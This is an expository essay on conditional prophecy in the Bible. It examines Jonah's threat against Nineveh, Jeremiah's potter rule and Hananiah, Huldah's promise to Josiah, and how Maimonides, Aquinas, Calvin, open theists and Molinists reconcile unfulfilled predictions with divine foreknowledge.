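Houston's theory fits the behaviour in these stories well. Ahab in his sackcloth and Hezekiah with his face to the wall both act like condemned men, and neither treats the prophet's words as a forecast he might check. The theory also allows for postponement, since a court can defer a sentence as well as quash it. It fits Jonah, who did not want his hearers to change, because it does not depend on the prophet's wishes. Chisholm better explains "perhaps they will listen", where God hopes in advance that he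 will not have to carry out the threat. The two accounts are compatible, because a judge may pass a real sentence in the hope that the offender will give him grounds to lift it.

Chisholm also writes for evangelicals who believe the Bible contains no errors, and he admits that they want to find its predictions reliable. Supposing an unstated condition is a convenient way to explain a failed prediction. But neither Houston's case nor Tiemeyer's comparison with Israel's neighbours depends on believing the Bible has no errors.

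### Omens and rituals in Mesopotamia

The kings of Assyria and Babylonia employed diviners to read signs of coming events, and they also received messages from prophets. Tiemeyer (2005), in *Prophecy as a Way of Cancelling Prophecy*, studies stories in which leaders act on such foreknowledge. Their actions sometimes prevent the predicted event and sometimes cause it. In other stories the event happens as foretold, but the people warned have had time to prepare. She concludes that these prophecies were meant to let people decide what to do, not to be inevitably fulfilled.

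In a passage that Chisholm quotes, she describes how people could revoke a bad prediction. They could do penance if a sin had caused it, or drop a plan if the prediction was a veiled warning against it. They could also use magic rituals, the best known of which is the *namburbi*, a Mesopotamian rite for undoing an evil that an omen had foretold. These remedies reflected an idea of fate unlike the Greek one. In her view, the Akkadian word for fate, *shimtu*, referred to what past experience gave reason to expect, and people could always at least try to change it.

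The comparison helps explain why the king of Nineveh acts as if everyone knew to take countermeasures against an announced evil. But his "Who knows?" is a Hebrew idiom that Israelites use elsewhere in the Bible, so he may be behaving like a pious Israelite.

A *namburbi* acts on the omen and leaves the client unchanged, whereas repentance under Jeremiah's rule requires a nation to stop doing evil. The other biblical cases are harder to classify. Hezekiah wept and Amos pleaded for small Jacob, but neither reformed anyone, and Ahab won his delay by tearing his clothes and fasting. Like the Ninevites, and unlike the client of a *namburbi*, these men appealed to a God who can refuse.

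Tiemeyer finds one biblical story in which a ritual seems to defeat a prophecy. The prophet Elisha promised the kings of Israel, Judah and Edom that they would take every fortified city in Moab (2 Kings 3). They took all of them except Kir Hareseth. There Mesha, the king of Moab, sacrificed his eldest son on the wall, "great anger" came upon Israel, and the army went home. Tiemeyer compares the sacrifice to a *namburbi* and says it was strong enough to revoke Elisha's prediction. Chisholm (2011) argues instead, in *Israel’s Retreat and the Failure of Prophecy in 2 Kings 3*, that God's promise depended on the Israelites finishing the campaign and that they lost the victory by retreating. On this reading, the episode belongs with the lapsed promises of Jeremiah 18. The narrator does not say whose anger it was or criticise the retreat. But he puts the sacrifice first, then the anger and then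 the withdrawal, which favours Tiemeyer's account of what stopped the army.

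## Which prophecies can be cancelled, and how to recognise a false one

In Deuteronomy, Moses gives the Israelites a test for prophets. If a prophet speaks in God's name and his prediction does not come true, God did not send the message, the prophet spoke presumptuously, and nobody need be afraid of him (18:21–22). The penalty for inventing a message is death (18:20). By this test Jonah was a false prophet, because Nineveh was still standing after forty days. So was Micah, because his prediction that Jerusalem would be ploughed up did not come true in Hezekiah's time. Yet the biblical writers treat both as true prophets.

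A historian can conclude that the biblical writers disagreed, an option Chisholm mentions but says evangelicals are inclined to reject. He proposes that the test covers only short-range predictions, because people needed to know at once whether to trust a prophet. This fits Micaiah, who told Ahab before a battle that if the king came home safely, God had not spoken through him (1 Kings 22:28). Ahab died in the battle. But Jonah's forty-day prediction was also short-range, so he would still fail the test.

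Rashbam, a twelfth-century French commentator and Rashi's grandson, instead reads an exception into the law. In a comment included in *Yirmeyahu's Confrontation With Chananyah*, a collection of biblical and medieval texts, he limits the test to cases where no repentance or good deeds might have led God to reconsider, and he cites Hezekiah and Nineveh. This exception removes the contradiction but makes the law much harder to apply. To convict a prophet, judges would have to show that nobody had repented or prayed, even privately, as Hezekiah did with his face to the wall.

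### Pratt's unspoken conditions

In a 2000 essay, Richard Pratt, a Reformed theologian whom Chisholm quotes at length, turned a similar exception into a general principle. Because Jeremiah's rule about the potter covers any nation, Pratt concludes that "all unqualified predictions were subject to implicit conditions". In his view, sincere repentance could affect any unqualified threat, and flagrant disobedience could cancel any unqualified promise.

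Pratt also holds the Calvinist belief that God has decreed everything that happens, so he has to explain how a decreed future can leave room for conditions. He answers that a prophecy differs from God's eternal decrees because it announces what God intends as things stand when the prophet speaks. He appeals to the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Calvinist belief, according to which God brings about his decrees partly through causes that act freely. People's reactions to a prophecy are among those causes, so God can fix the outcome and still let it depend on how they react.

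Pratt's best evidence is the exceptions, in which God forbids a prophet to pray for the people, declares that he will not relent, or swears an oath. Pratt reasons that God would not need to do this if every prediction were already final. On this view, ancient hearers knew that an ordinary threat could still be cancelled, which is why they fasted when they heard one.

The elders who defended Jeremiah by citing Micah's lapsed threat support this view. The king of Nineveh supports it less, because he would not have needed to ask "Who knows?" if he had known the threat was conditional. The argument from oaths also has a gap, because people swear to add weight to a statement without implying that everything they say unsworn is provisional.

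Other evangelical scholars take nearly the same position. Derek Kidner thought any prediction could be revised unless God had expressly called it irreversible. Walter Kaiser finds a stated or unstated "unless" in almost all predictions, with a few covenants as the exceptions.

### Talbert's criteria

Talbert, who teaches theology at BJU Seminary in South Carolina, thinks Pratt, Kidner and Kaiser have treated a narrow exception as a rule. He argues that God uses some prophecies to change the hearers' conduct, but also announces things he means to do whatever anyone does. Talbert finds that biblical threats lapse when the people threatened repent or when somebody intercedes for them. Promises lapse only when those who received them do evil and stop listening to God. King Saul lost a lasting dynasty in this way, and he first learned that God would have given him one when the prophet Samuel told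 him it was gone (1 Samuel 13:13–14).

A lapsed threat may come back, so the people it spared may have gained only a delay. Even if a prophecy's fulfilment depends on a condition, that does not excuse a prophet for getting the details wrong.

Talbert tests the second restriction against the death of Ahab. Elijah told the king that dogs would lick up his blood where they had licked up Naboth's (1 Kings 21:19). Naboth came from Jezreel, and most readers assume that he died there. When Ahab died, the dogs licked his blood at the pool of Samaria, about 25 miles away, and the narrator calls this the fulfilment of God's word (22:38). Chisholm attributes the mismatch to human freedom, arguing that God let the king's men take the body where they liked and that the prophecy still came true in essence. Talbert replies that neither repentance nor disobedience caused the change of place, and that a God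 who knew the right place would not have named the wrong one.

Talbert's own solution is that "Samaria" here means the region, which included Jezreel. God does send Elijah to find Ahab "in Samaria", in Naboth's vineyard, and the vineyard was in Jezreel (21:1, 18). That reading is harder to apply to the account of Ahab's death, where the men have just brought the king to Samaria and buried him, most naturally in his capital. Benjamin Foreman proposes instead that Naboth stood trial and died in the city of Samaria. Whoever is right about the geography, Talbert has a good reason for rejecting Chisholm's explanation, because Jeremiah's rule concerns what a nation does and doesn't explain why a prophecy would name the wrong place.

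### Signs that a prophecy is final

If only some prophecies can be cancelled, hearers need a way to tell which. Talbert and Pratt point to much the same signs, none of which appears in Jonah's five words or in Micah's threat against Jerusalem.

A divine oath is the clearest sign that a prophecy cannot be cancelled. God withdrew his promise that Eli's family would be priests for ever, but he then swore that no sacrifice would ever atone for their guilt (1 Samuel 3:14), and the family lost its office in the reign of Solomon. Talbert's other examples include the promise of descendants to Abraham and the everlasting priesthood in Psalm 110:4, where God "has sworn and will not relent". He also includes prophecies on which God stakes his own identity, such as the announcement in Isaiah 44 that Cyrus will have Jerusalem rebuilt.

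A plain declaration that God will not relent is less reliable. Amos opens with judgments on Israel's neighbours and finally on Israel itself (2:6), each containing a phrase that Talbert quotes as "I will not relent". Yet in chapter 7 God relents twice, first from sending locusts and then from sending fire, when Amos begs him to spare Israel. One could answer that neither was the punishment God had declared final, in which case the declaration settles that Israel will suffer but leaves open how and when.

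In a sermon at the temple, Jeremiah told the people of Judah that God would let them stay in the land if they mended their ways (7:3–7). A few verses later, God forbids him to pray for them. Talbert concludes that the offer had expired and the prophecy had in effect become unconditional. He suspects that Judah passed the point of no return under King Manasseh, whose crimes the writer of Kings blames for the fall of Jerusalem.

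But during the final siege Jeremiah was still telling Zedekiah that the city would not burn if he surrendered, and Talbert accepts that this offer was real. The two passages are consistent only if God had decided that Judah would be defeated but not that Jerusalem would burn. On that reading, people can save less after a ban on prayer than before it, but they may still be able to save a good deal.

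Talbert also recognises prophecies that are final without any formula. Some state a condition that God guarantees will be met. Jeremiah 29 promises that the exiles in Babylon will return after seventy years, when they seek God, and that they will seek him. In Daniel 9, Daniel reads this prophecy and prays in much the same words. Other final prophecies describe God's long-range plan for history, such as the succession of empires in Daniel 2 and 7 or the disasters in the book of Revelation. These visions cover the world to the end of history, whereas the promises in Jeremiah 18 and the threat in Jonah concern a particular nation in its own time.

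Scholars call such visions apocalyptic, and the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber argued in *Prophecy, apocalyptic, and the historical hour* (1957) that they differ in principle from prophecy. For Buber, a prophet speaks to people who can still decide, and their decision helps determine what God will do. When the prophet announces a disaster, he is giving them a choice. An apocalyptic writer believes the future is already settled and reveals its course to readers who cannot change it. Buber's model prophet is Jeremiah, and his main example of apocalyptic writing is Fourth Ezra, a Jewish work from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Second Temple in AD 70.

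The contrast is useful because it draws attention to the position of the people who hear a prediction, rather than to its wording. Jonah's message sounded as fixed as anything in Daniel, but he shouted it in the streets of the city it threatened. A single book can contain both kinds of prophecy. In Daniel 4, Daniel explains to Nebuchadnezzar a dream in which heaven has decreed his humiliation, then advises him to give up his sins in the hope that his prosperity may last longer. This is one of the book's stories, and the visions come later, but the editor who joined them kept both views of prophecy.

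### Jeremiah against Hananiah

Deuteronomy's test became urgent in Jerusalem in 593 BC. Four years earlier Nebuchadnezzar had carried off the king, many leading Judeans and vessels from the temple. Jeremiah wore a yoke on his neck to show that Judah must submit to Babylon. Hananiah, a prophet from Gibeon, announced in the temple that God had broken Babylon's yoke and would bring back the vessels and the exiles within two years. Jeremiah answered, "Amen! May the Lord do so." Then he reminded Hananiah that earlier prophets had foretold war, disaster and plague against many countries. If a prophet foretells peace, he said, people will know that God truly sent him when his word comes true (28:8–9).

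The twelfth-century jurist and philosopher Moses Maimonides (Rambam) based a legal rule on this reply in *Yesodei HaTorah*, the opening part of his code of Jewish law. If a prophet foretells a death, a war or a famine that does not come, nobody may call him false on that account. God is merciful, and the people may have repented, like the Ninevites, or had their sentence suspended, like Hezekiah. If the prophet foretells something good and it does not come, he is certainly false, because God never takes back a good decree, even a conditional one. Only promises can therefore test a prophet, and they must come true in every detail. *Testing Prophecy*, an essay from Rabbi Sacks Legacy, applies the rule to Jonah, who was wrong to think he had failed when Nineveh survived.

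Maimonides knew the objection that a promise might also depend on conduct. Jacob feared his brother Esau even though God had promised to protect him, and the rabbis explained that Jacob was afraid he had lost the promise through his sins. According to the notes in *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, Maimonides answered that a promise God makes to one person in private may lapse, but one a prophet has made in public cannot. Otherwise, a prophet whose good news failed could always say that the people had not deserved it, and nobody could ever test a prophet. This states the danger of conditional prophecy clearly, but it is a weak argument about God. It explains why a community would want promises to be irrevocable without proving that they are.

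Maimonides' rule also seems to contradict Jeremiah himself. In the potter's rule, God says he will withdraw the good he intended for a nation if it does evil (18:9–10). Yair Hoffman, in an extract on Scriptural Mormonism (2026), reads this as flatly denying that true prophecy must come true, and calls it unique in the book of Jeremiah. Medieval commentators, who took the book as one man's consistent teaching, had to reconcile the two chapters or reject Maimonides' rule.

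Radak tried to reconcile them by arguing that God always delivers the good he promises, but may take it away afterwards if the people sin. This fits Eli's family, who served as priests for generations before they lost the office. It fits the wording of Jeremiah 18 less well, since God speaks there of good that he "said" he would do, as if he had not done it yet.

Joseph ibn Kaspi, a fourteenth-century philosopher from Provence, rejected the rule that Moses's test for false prophets applies only to promises of good. He objects that Moses speaks of prophets in general, and that an interpreter who inserts "when they promise good" could just as well insert "when they threaten evil". He proposes to sort prophecies by their wording. If a prophet states a condition and it is met, but the predicted result does not follow, he is false. If he states none, people cannot know whether God had one in mind,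 so a court must leave the prophet to God. Ibn Kaspi thinks that Jonah himself did not know whether Nineveh's sentence was absolute and had to wait out the forty days.

This is a more honest position than Maimonides', but it gives up most of the test, since many biblical predictions have no stated condition. Ibn Kaspi also doesn't apply it consistently. Earlier in the same comment, he says that Jeremiah would have been a false prophet if Hananiah had not died by the predicted time, though Jeremiah attached no condition to that prediction.

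His better reason for treating promises and threats differently is their effect on the hearers. An unqualified threat does no harm, because it frightens people into examining their conduct. But an unqualified promise makes them complacent, so a prophet with good news should always state the condition.

Abarbanel doubted that Jeremiah had laid down a rule that only promises can be tested. He argued that the sentence about earlier prophets of war would then have no purpose. He read Jeremiah as warning Hananiah not to expect belief just because his news is pleasant. When a prophet contradicts a long line of predecessors by promising peace, people are right to wait and see what happens. *How Do We Know a True Prophet?* (Diamond, 2021) cites a modern Hebrew commentary with a similar view, that a prophet whose message matches his audience's hopes needs outside confirmation. The wording of Jeremiah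 28:9 supports both readings, because Jeremiah speaks only of what a fulfilled promise proves and never says that a failed threat proves nothing.

Babylon did not fall within two years but went on to destroy Jerusalem, and under Maimonides' rule that alone makes Hananiah a false prophet. Pratt's principle and Talbert's criteria do not settle the matter, because Hananiah could have pleaded that Judah went on sinning and forfeited the promise. The narrator settles it before the two years run out. Jeremiah tells Hananiah that God did not send him and that he will die within the year, and Hananiah dies in the seventh month, two months after his announcement.

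The rabbis took that deadline seriously. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, Hananiah dies on the last day of the year, after telling his sons to hide his death until the next day so that Jeremiah would look like the liar. By Maimonides' rule the trick would have been pointless, since Jeremiah's prediction was a threat and its failure would not have proved him a false prophet.

### Huldah's promise to Josiah

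The prophetess Huldah's promise to King Josiah is harder to explain, because nobody in the Bible doubts her. In 622 BC, during repairs to the temple, the high priest Hilkiah found a book of the law, and Josiah, horrified by its curses, sent to Huldah. She told him that disaster would fall on Jerusalem and that God's anger would not be quenched. But because Josiah had humbled himself, God would gather him to his grave "in peace", and he would not see the disaster (2 Kings 22:15–20). Thirteen years later, Josiah tried to stop Pharaoh Necho from marching north to help the Assyrians, and the Egyptians killed him at the age of thirty-nine.

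The historians Mordechai Cogan and Hayim Tadmor call Huldah's words a striking example of unfulfilled prophecy. Chisholm treats the promise as conditional and blames Josiah for getting involved in international politics, though the king did die before Jerusalem fell. Talbert replies that politics is a king's job. He argues that Huldah explains "in peace" in her next words, which say that Josiah will not live to see the catastrophe. The Babylonians began deporting Judeans four years after his death. On this reading the prophecy came true exactly, and it would have failed if Josiah had lived to see the catastrophe, even if he had then died peacefully of old age.

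Talbert's reading clears Huldah of false prophecy even under Maimonides' rule, but it strains the words "in peace". When Jeremiah promises Zedekiah that he will die in peace, he means that the king will not die by the sword (34:4–5). Few people who heard Huldah can have expected Josiah to die in battle. The Chronicler seems to have noticed the difficulty. He keeps her promise and adds a scene, absent from Kings, in which Necho warns Josiah that God is with the Egyptians, and Josiah ignores words that came "from the mouth of God" (2 Chronicles 35:21–22). Talbert admits that this scene is the only evidence that could support reading the promise as conditional, and that Chisholm never uses it. The mismatch between the promise and Josiah's death at least suggests that the oracle is older than his death, since a writer inventing it afterwards would have had no reason to choose the words "in peace".

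Huldah's threat is as hard to reconcile with the potter's rule as her promise is. After hearing it, Josiah made the most thorough religious reform in the books of Kings, and the narrator says that no king before him had turned (*shuv*) to God so completely. God still did not turn from his anger, because of what Manasseh had done (2 Kings 23:25–26). Pratt could answer that the threat was one of the exceptions, since Huldah had said that God's anger would not be quenched. Like Ahab, Josiah won only a postponement until after his death.

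### Adventists and Fatima

Seventh-day Adventists have argued about conditional prophecy because their church grew out of a movement that had calculated from the book of Daniel that Christ would return in October 1844. Ellen White, whom Adventists regard as a prophet, wrote in her early years that time was almost finished. When critics pointed out that the end had not come, she replied in 1883 that both God's promises and his threats are conditional. In 1980 the theologian Desmond Ford went further and argued that Christ could have returned in the first century.

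Scriptural Mormonism (2025) reproduces part of a list of conditional prophecies by William Johnsson, an Adventist scholar. The list includes Jonah, Hezekiah's illness, the potter's rule and Isaiah's promise that the willing and obedient will eat the good of the land. Johnsson held that such prophecies are conditional but that the apocalyptic outlines of history in Daniel and Revelation are not. This distinction is close to Buber's. It also protects the calculation that led to 1844, which Adventists still accept, with a different explanation of what happened that year. White's reply does not fit neatly with this distinction, because Christ's return is the climax of the apocalyptic outlines. Adventists usually reconcile the two by saying that the return is certain and only its timing depends on the church, which means that no delay can prove the prediction false.

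In 2000 the Vatican published the last part of the "secret" of Fatima. Three children in Portugal had reported visions of the Virgin Mary in 1917, and one of them, Lúcia dos Santos, wrote this part down in 1944. It describes soldiers killing a "bishop dressed in white" outside a ruined city. Pope John Paul II connected it with the gunman who shot him in 1981, although he survived. In the official commentary, Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, wrote that the vision was meant to rouse people to change the future, not to show them a fixed one. He wrote that the pope's survival showed that destiny can be changed.

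Ratzinger thus reads a vision full of apocalyptic images as prophecy in Buber's sense. The public message of Fatima, a call to prayer and penance, had circulated for decades, so Catholics could have been responding to that. But only a few popes and officials had read this vision before the shooting. The Ninevites heard the threat before they changed and escaped, whereas the Church published the Fatima threat after the escape, with an explanation of why it had not come true.

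### When a condition excuses any failure

Chisholm applies the idea of an unstated condition to several more prophecies, and his examples show how far it can be stretched. Ezekiel announced that Nebuchadnezzar would break into the Phoenician port of Tyre, kill its people and throw down its pillars (26:7–11). The siege lasted thirteen years, and in 571 BC Ezekiel himself acknowledged that the king had gained nothing from it (29:17–18). He said God would give Nebuchadnezzar Egypt instead, and that it would lie desolate for forty years. Nebuchadnezzar apparently did invade Egypt a few years later, but its king, Amasis, had a long and fairly prosperous reign.

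For Tyre, Chisholm follows the commentator Daniel Block, who thinks that the city accepted Babylonian rule and that God took this as submission to his plan. Tyre does seem to have changed by becoming a vassal of Babylon, but Ezekiel never connects this with the outcome. For Egypt, Chisholm can only propose that circumstances unknown to us made God lenient. The only evidence for those circumstances is that the prophecy failed, and anyone could defend a false prophet in the same way.

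Failed promises are even easier to excuse, because people have nearly always done something wrong. Around 520 BC the prophet Haggai announced that God would very soon overthrow kingdoms, fill the rebuilt temple with splendour and make Zerubbabel, the governor of Judah, his chosen ruler. None of this happened. Chisholm calls the promise conditional and expects God to fulfil its essence one day. According to 929, an Israeli Bible-study project, Malbim similarly thought that messianic promises from this period had depended on the nation's righteousness. Maimonides' rule would not allow this excuse. But if nobody can find another fulfilment for Haggai's words, the rule also makes Haggai a false prophet, even though his book is in the Bible.

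A condition explains a failed prophecy only if there is evidence for it besides the failure itself. Talbert's criteria help because they require an interpreter to name the repentance, intercession or disobedience that made the difference. That change must also come after the warning and before the deadline, and the record of it should not depend on the prophet's own defenders. Within the story, Nineveh meets all these requirements. Micah's threat meets them less securely, because the evidence for Hezekiah's response comes from elders who were trying to save Jeremiah's life. Jeremiah's offer to Zedekiah does not need these tests, because he stated the condition in advance.

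## Whether God changes his mind and whether a cancelled threat was true

Readers who accept Jonah as a true prophet still have to explain the sentence he preached. Most Jewish and Christian theologians have wanted to hold four beliefs that cannot all be true as they stand:

1. God knows everything that will happen.
2. God never says what he knows to be false.
3. God said, through Jonah, that Nineveh would fall in forty days.
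4. Nineveh did not fall.

If God knows everything that will happen, he knew that Nineveh would survive, so he announced something he knew was false. Hardly any theologians have been willing to say that God lied. Some have argued that Nineveh did fall in a sense, others that Jonah's words were not a plain prediction, and others that God did not know how the Ninevites would respond. This dispute overlaps with the one over whether God ever changes his mind, since a God who always knew what he would do seems to have nothing to change his mind about.

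### Verses on both sides

In 1 Samuel 15, King Saul disobeys an order to destroy the Amalekites and all their livestock. God tells Samuel that he regrets making Saul king (15:11). Samuel then tells Saul that God does not lie or change his mind, "for he is not a man" (15:29), and the narrator ends the chapter by repeating that God regretted his choice (15:35). All three verses use the Hebrew verb *niham*, as does Jonah 3:10, where God relents over Nineveh. Balaam, a foreign seer whom the king of Moab hired to curse Israel, also says that God is not a man who would lie or change his mind (Numbers 23:19).

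John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, took literally the statements by Samuel and Balaam that God does not change his mind, and read God's regret as a figure of speech. In the *Institutes of the Christian Religion* he argues that people regret a decision only if they did not know what would follow, could not avoid it, or decided in haste, none of which can be true of God. When biblical writers say that God "repents", they mean that he changes what he does while his plan, will and feelings stay the same.

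Gregory Boyd, an American pastor and theologian, finds this hard to reconcile with Jeremiah 26, where God says that he may relent if the people listen. *What is the significance of Jeremiah 26:2–3?* (2008), on Boyd's website ReKnew, asks what God could be revealing about himself by saying this if he never changes his mind. A Calvinist can answer that God reveals how he will treat people who reform. Even so, Calvin's argument works better for Saul than for Nineveh. In Saul's case God is said to regret a past choice, which would mean wishing it undone, whereas at Nineveh he only declines to carry out a punishment. A judge who suspends a sentence because the offender has reformed need not have been ignorant, weak or hasty when he passed it.

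Chisholm's distinction between unconditional and conditional announcements is one way to reconcile these verses. Samuel and Balaam would then mean only that God will not go back on two particular decisions, to take the kingdom from Saul and to bless Israel. This removes most of the conflict, but both men give a general reason, that God is not a man, which sounds as if he could never relent. Hosea makes this less certain, because there God gives the same reason for holding back his anger, "for I am God and not a man" (11:9). The phrase contrasts God with unreliable people in Samuel and Numbers, and with vengeful people in Hosea.

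The Calvinist preacher John Piper goes further than Calvin and accepts a real change in God's mind. He argues in *Answering Greg Boyd's Openness of God Texts* that God's resolve to punish a people fits their present conduct and changes when their conduct does, and that God foresees both changes. In Piper's view, God also foresaw his sorrow over Saul and had good reasons to make him king anyway. One may doubt that this is a change of mind, since a teacher who plans to be strict until Christmas and lenient afterwards does not change her mind at Christmas.

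### Augustine: Nineveh did fall

Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, argued in *The City of God* that the prediction came true. He was answering Christians who thought that God's threats of eternal punishment might be empty. They could cite Nineveh as a precedent, so he had reason to deny that the threat against it had lapsed. He says that God destroys sinners either by punishing them, as he did the people of Sodom, or by destroying their sins through repentance, as he did in Nineveh. On this account, the wicked Nineveh fell and a good one took its place, with the same walls and houses, and God had known all along that his words would come true in this milder sense.

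In a sermon in Carthage, included in *Expositions on the Book of Psalms*, Augustine compares Nineveh with Saul the persecutor, who was overthrown so that Paul the preacher could be built. He tells his listeners that Carthage too would be "happily overthrown" if the crowds gave up their amusements and ran to church.

Some rabbis had reached much the same result through the double meaning of Jonah's Hebrew verb. Augustine, who did not read Hebrew, relied on metaphor, and Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, found the weakness in that approach. When Daniel describes a stone that shatters a statue, the literal meaning is what the image stands for. But Jonah's words describe the ruin of a city and stand for nothing further. In *Question Twelve* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, Aquinas concludes that the physical destruction is their literal sense and the destruction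 of evil ways only a moral one.

An Augustinian can reply that God, not Jonah, decides what the words mean. But then God chose words he knew the whole city would misunderstand, which is awkward for Augustine, who wrote two treatises against lying. This reading also makes the prophecy hard to falsify, because if either ruin or reform would have fulfilled it, Jonah ruled out only that Nineveh would stay as it was.

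### Aquinas: what Nineveh was heading for

Aquinas accepted that the city survived and reconsidered what Jonah had asserted about it. In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 171, "Prophecy"), he says that God knows future events in two ways. Because God is outside time, he sees each event itself, as if it were present. He also sees events in their causes, that is, he sees what the present state of things is leading to. Causes can fail to have their usual effects when something else intervenes.

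God always has both kinds of knowledge, but a prophet may receive only one. When Isaiah announced that a virgin would conceive, God had shown him the event itself, so it had to happen. Jonah learned only what the moral causes at work in Nineveh were leading to. His message meant that the city's conduct at the time called for destruction. That was true when he said it, and the Ninevites' later reform did not make it false.

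Aquinas calls such a message a prophecy of threat. In *The Division of Prophecy*, he distinguishes it from prophecies of what God will do by himself and of what people will freely do, and says it is "not always fulfilled". He puts promises in the same class, whereas Maimonides held that a public promise never lapses. Aquinas names the class after threats because, in his view, God is readier to soften a punishment than to withdraw a benefit.

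This account does not require God's knowledge to force anyone to act. *The Veracity of Prophecy and Christ's Knowledge* (Gaine, 2016) explains this with Aquinas's example of watching Socrates sit down. The observer is certain that Socrates is sitting, but Socrates could have stayed standing. God sees the Ninevites repent in the same way, though for them this is still in the future.

In *Question Twelve*, Aquinas compares a prophet's threat to a doctor's prognosis. He argues that a doctor who says "that man will die" does not speak falsely if something then saves the patient, because when the doctor spoke, the man was going to die. He sees that this makes Isaiah's message to Hezekiah ("you shall die") look like something any physician could have told the king. He answers that a doctor can judge the state of a body, but only God can reveal what a person or a city deserves.

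Most people would say the doctor was wrong, though he had good grounds for his opinion. Jonah's Hebrew participle helps Aquinas a little, since a city can be about to fall and not fall. Isaiah's message is harder to explain this way, because he added that the king would not recover.

A more serious fault in the comparison is that the doctor does not know about the cure. If he knew that it would arrive the next morning and still said "you will die", he would be deceiving his patient, even if he described the disease accurately. Aquinas's reply depends on distinguishing God's sentence from his plan. The sentence is what a case deserves, as in a trial, and can change when the case does, while the plan is fixed from eternity. God may show a prophet the sentence without the plan, and withholding something is not lying.

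Augustine had already rejected a similar defence. Some of his opponents said that the threats of hell were true because sinners deserved to suffer, not because they would actually suffer. Aquinas says something very close to this about Nineveh. He could answer that Jesus foretold the outcome itself when he spoke of eternal punishment, but neither Jesus nor Jonah states a condition, so the wording can't account for the difference. Augustine's explanation is that the Ninevites repented while they were still alive and could change, whereas the damned no longer can.

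In *When the Son of Man Didn't Come* (2016), a group of scholars treats Jesus' prediction of his return within a generation as conditional. Gaine, a Dominican at Oxford, objects that they come close to confusing a prophecy's success with its truth. A threat that brings people to repent has succeeded, but it is true only if it matched something in the world when the prophet spoke. Aquinas's account is useful because it explains what the threat matched, namely the causes then at work. Gaine proposes that in Jesus' case these causes were his preaching and people's response to it. He admits that we have to identify them from their later absence, which makes the defence weaker than it is for Nineveh, where the narrator describes both the evil and the change.

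### Calvin: a condition that nobody stated

Calvin argued that Jonah's prophecy contained a "tacit condition". He reasoned that God could have destroyed Nineveh without notice, so God must have sent the warning to reform the people, and the prediction that Nineveh would fall "was uttered to prevent its fall". Calvin's best evidence is Genesis 20, where King Abimelech takes Abraham's wife Sarah and God tells him that he is a dead man. After Abimelech protests his innocence, God says that he will live if he returns her and die if he does not. The second statement shows that the first was conditional, although it sounded final.

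Calvin adds that the condition, though unstated, is "easily understood". Yet in *Lecture Seventy-ninth*, on Jonah 3:10, he says that the Ninevites could only suppose that God had decreed their destruction, because God had said so. If the hearers could not have noticed the condition, it is odd to call it part of the message. Calvin says that God adapts himself to human understanding in his word, while his secret plan never changes. This explains why God would speak this way, but it does not make the condition easier to notice.

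Piper has a better answer. He argues that if everyone in a family or community knows that repentance brings mercy, a threat need not mention it each time. Ligonier's *Unspoken Conditions* (2013), a short study from a Calvinist teaching ministry, similarly argues that God did not have to repeat the conditions because he had already revealed his character. The argument fits Hezekiah, who prayed at once, better than the Ninevites, who had received no such revelation.

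Calvinists also believe that God decreed the Ninevites' repentance. Like Pratt, they can appeal to the Westminster Confession and count Jonah's warning among the causes through which God carries out his decrees. The ESV Reformation Study Bible's note on Jonah 3:10 says more simply that God ordains the means as well as the ends. But if God decreed both the warning and the repentance, he threatened to do something he had already arranged not to do.

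### Open theism: the future was not settled

Open theists think that God knows everything there is to know, but that part of the future is not yet settled because it depends on people's free choices. John Sanders and Boyd are among the best-known defenders of this view. In an extract from his book *God of the Possible* on ReKnew (2015), Boyd writes that God is the God of future possibilities as well as future certainties.

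ReKnew's *What is the significance of Jonah 1:2; 3:2, 4–10; 4:2?* (2008) applies the open view of the future to Nineveh. If the whole future were settled and known, both God's statement that he planned to destroy the city and the statement that he changed his mind would have been insincere. On the open view, God meant to destroy Nineveh, the people did something that had not been settled beforehand, and he decided otherwise. This is the plainest way to read Jonah 3:10. The page also points out that Jonah lists God's readiness to change his mind among his great qualities (4:2).

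Piper replies that the threat would have been insincere only if God would have spared the Ninevites without repentance or destroyed them in spite of it, and neither was the case. It also makes no difference that God knew they would repent, because the warning may have been how he brought that about. This is a good reply to the charge of insincerity, since a warning can be serious even if the person who gives it is sure that it will work.

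Piper then turns the charge against Boyd, who agrees that God's threats contain an unstated condition. If so, God told Hezekiah "you shall die" when he meant "you might die". Piper says an open theist must conclude that God's statement about Nineveh was conditional and did not express a certainty, and Oord concludes this in *The Bible Proves Open Theology?*. The puzzle therefore remains even if God lacks foreknowledge. If God did not know what the Ninevites would do but told them flatly that their city would fall, he presented an open question as settled. If he believed what he said, he might not have been lying, but he was mistaken.

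Open theists also rely on verses in which God seems to be finding things out. He says "perhaps" to Jeremiah, and in Jeremiah 3:7 he says he had thought Israel would come back to him. According to Piper, Boyd explains the second verse by saying that God judged the probabilities correctly and the people made the less likely choice. Piper answers that God would still have believed something false. He also cites Genesis 18:21, where God says he will go down to Sodom to see whether the outcry against it is justified. Open theists believe that God knows everything about the present, so they cannot take this verse literally. This weakens the argument that such language must be literal, though it does not show that "perhaps" is a figure of speech.

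### Molinism: what the Ninevites would do if warned

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, wanted to reconcile God's complete foreknowledge with a strong kind of human freedom, in which nothing, not even God's decree, settles a person's choice in advance. He proposed that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Molina called this *middle knowledge* because it comes between God's knowledge of what could happen and his knowledge of what will happen, which depends on what he decides to create.

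On this theory, God knew before deciding anything that the Ninevites would freely repent if Jonah came and shouted his five words, and he may have known that they would not repent otherwise. Having decided to send Jonah, he therefore knew that they would repent, and their repentance was still free.

Molinists find this kind of knowledge in 1 Samuel 23. David, hiding from Saul in Keilah, asks God whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says they will, so David leaves and is never handed over. God's answer was about what they would do if David stayed. David understood this without being told, so the story also gives Calvin another example of a flat statement with an unspoken "if".

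Robert Adams, an American philosopher, pressed the main objection in 1977. If a choice is really free and the situation never arises, nothing seems to make it true that the person would have chosen one way rather than the other. The Ninevites' character might have made repentance likely, but God is supposed to have been certain. Alvin Plantinga, who had revived Molina's idea, replied that he was surer that some statements about what people would freely have done are true than that every truth needs something to make it true. His reply has some force, because anyone who says that a warning saved a city is relying on a belief about what would have happened without it.

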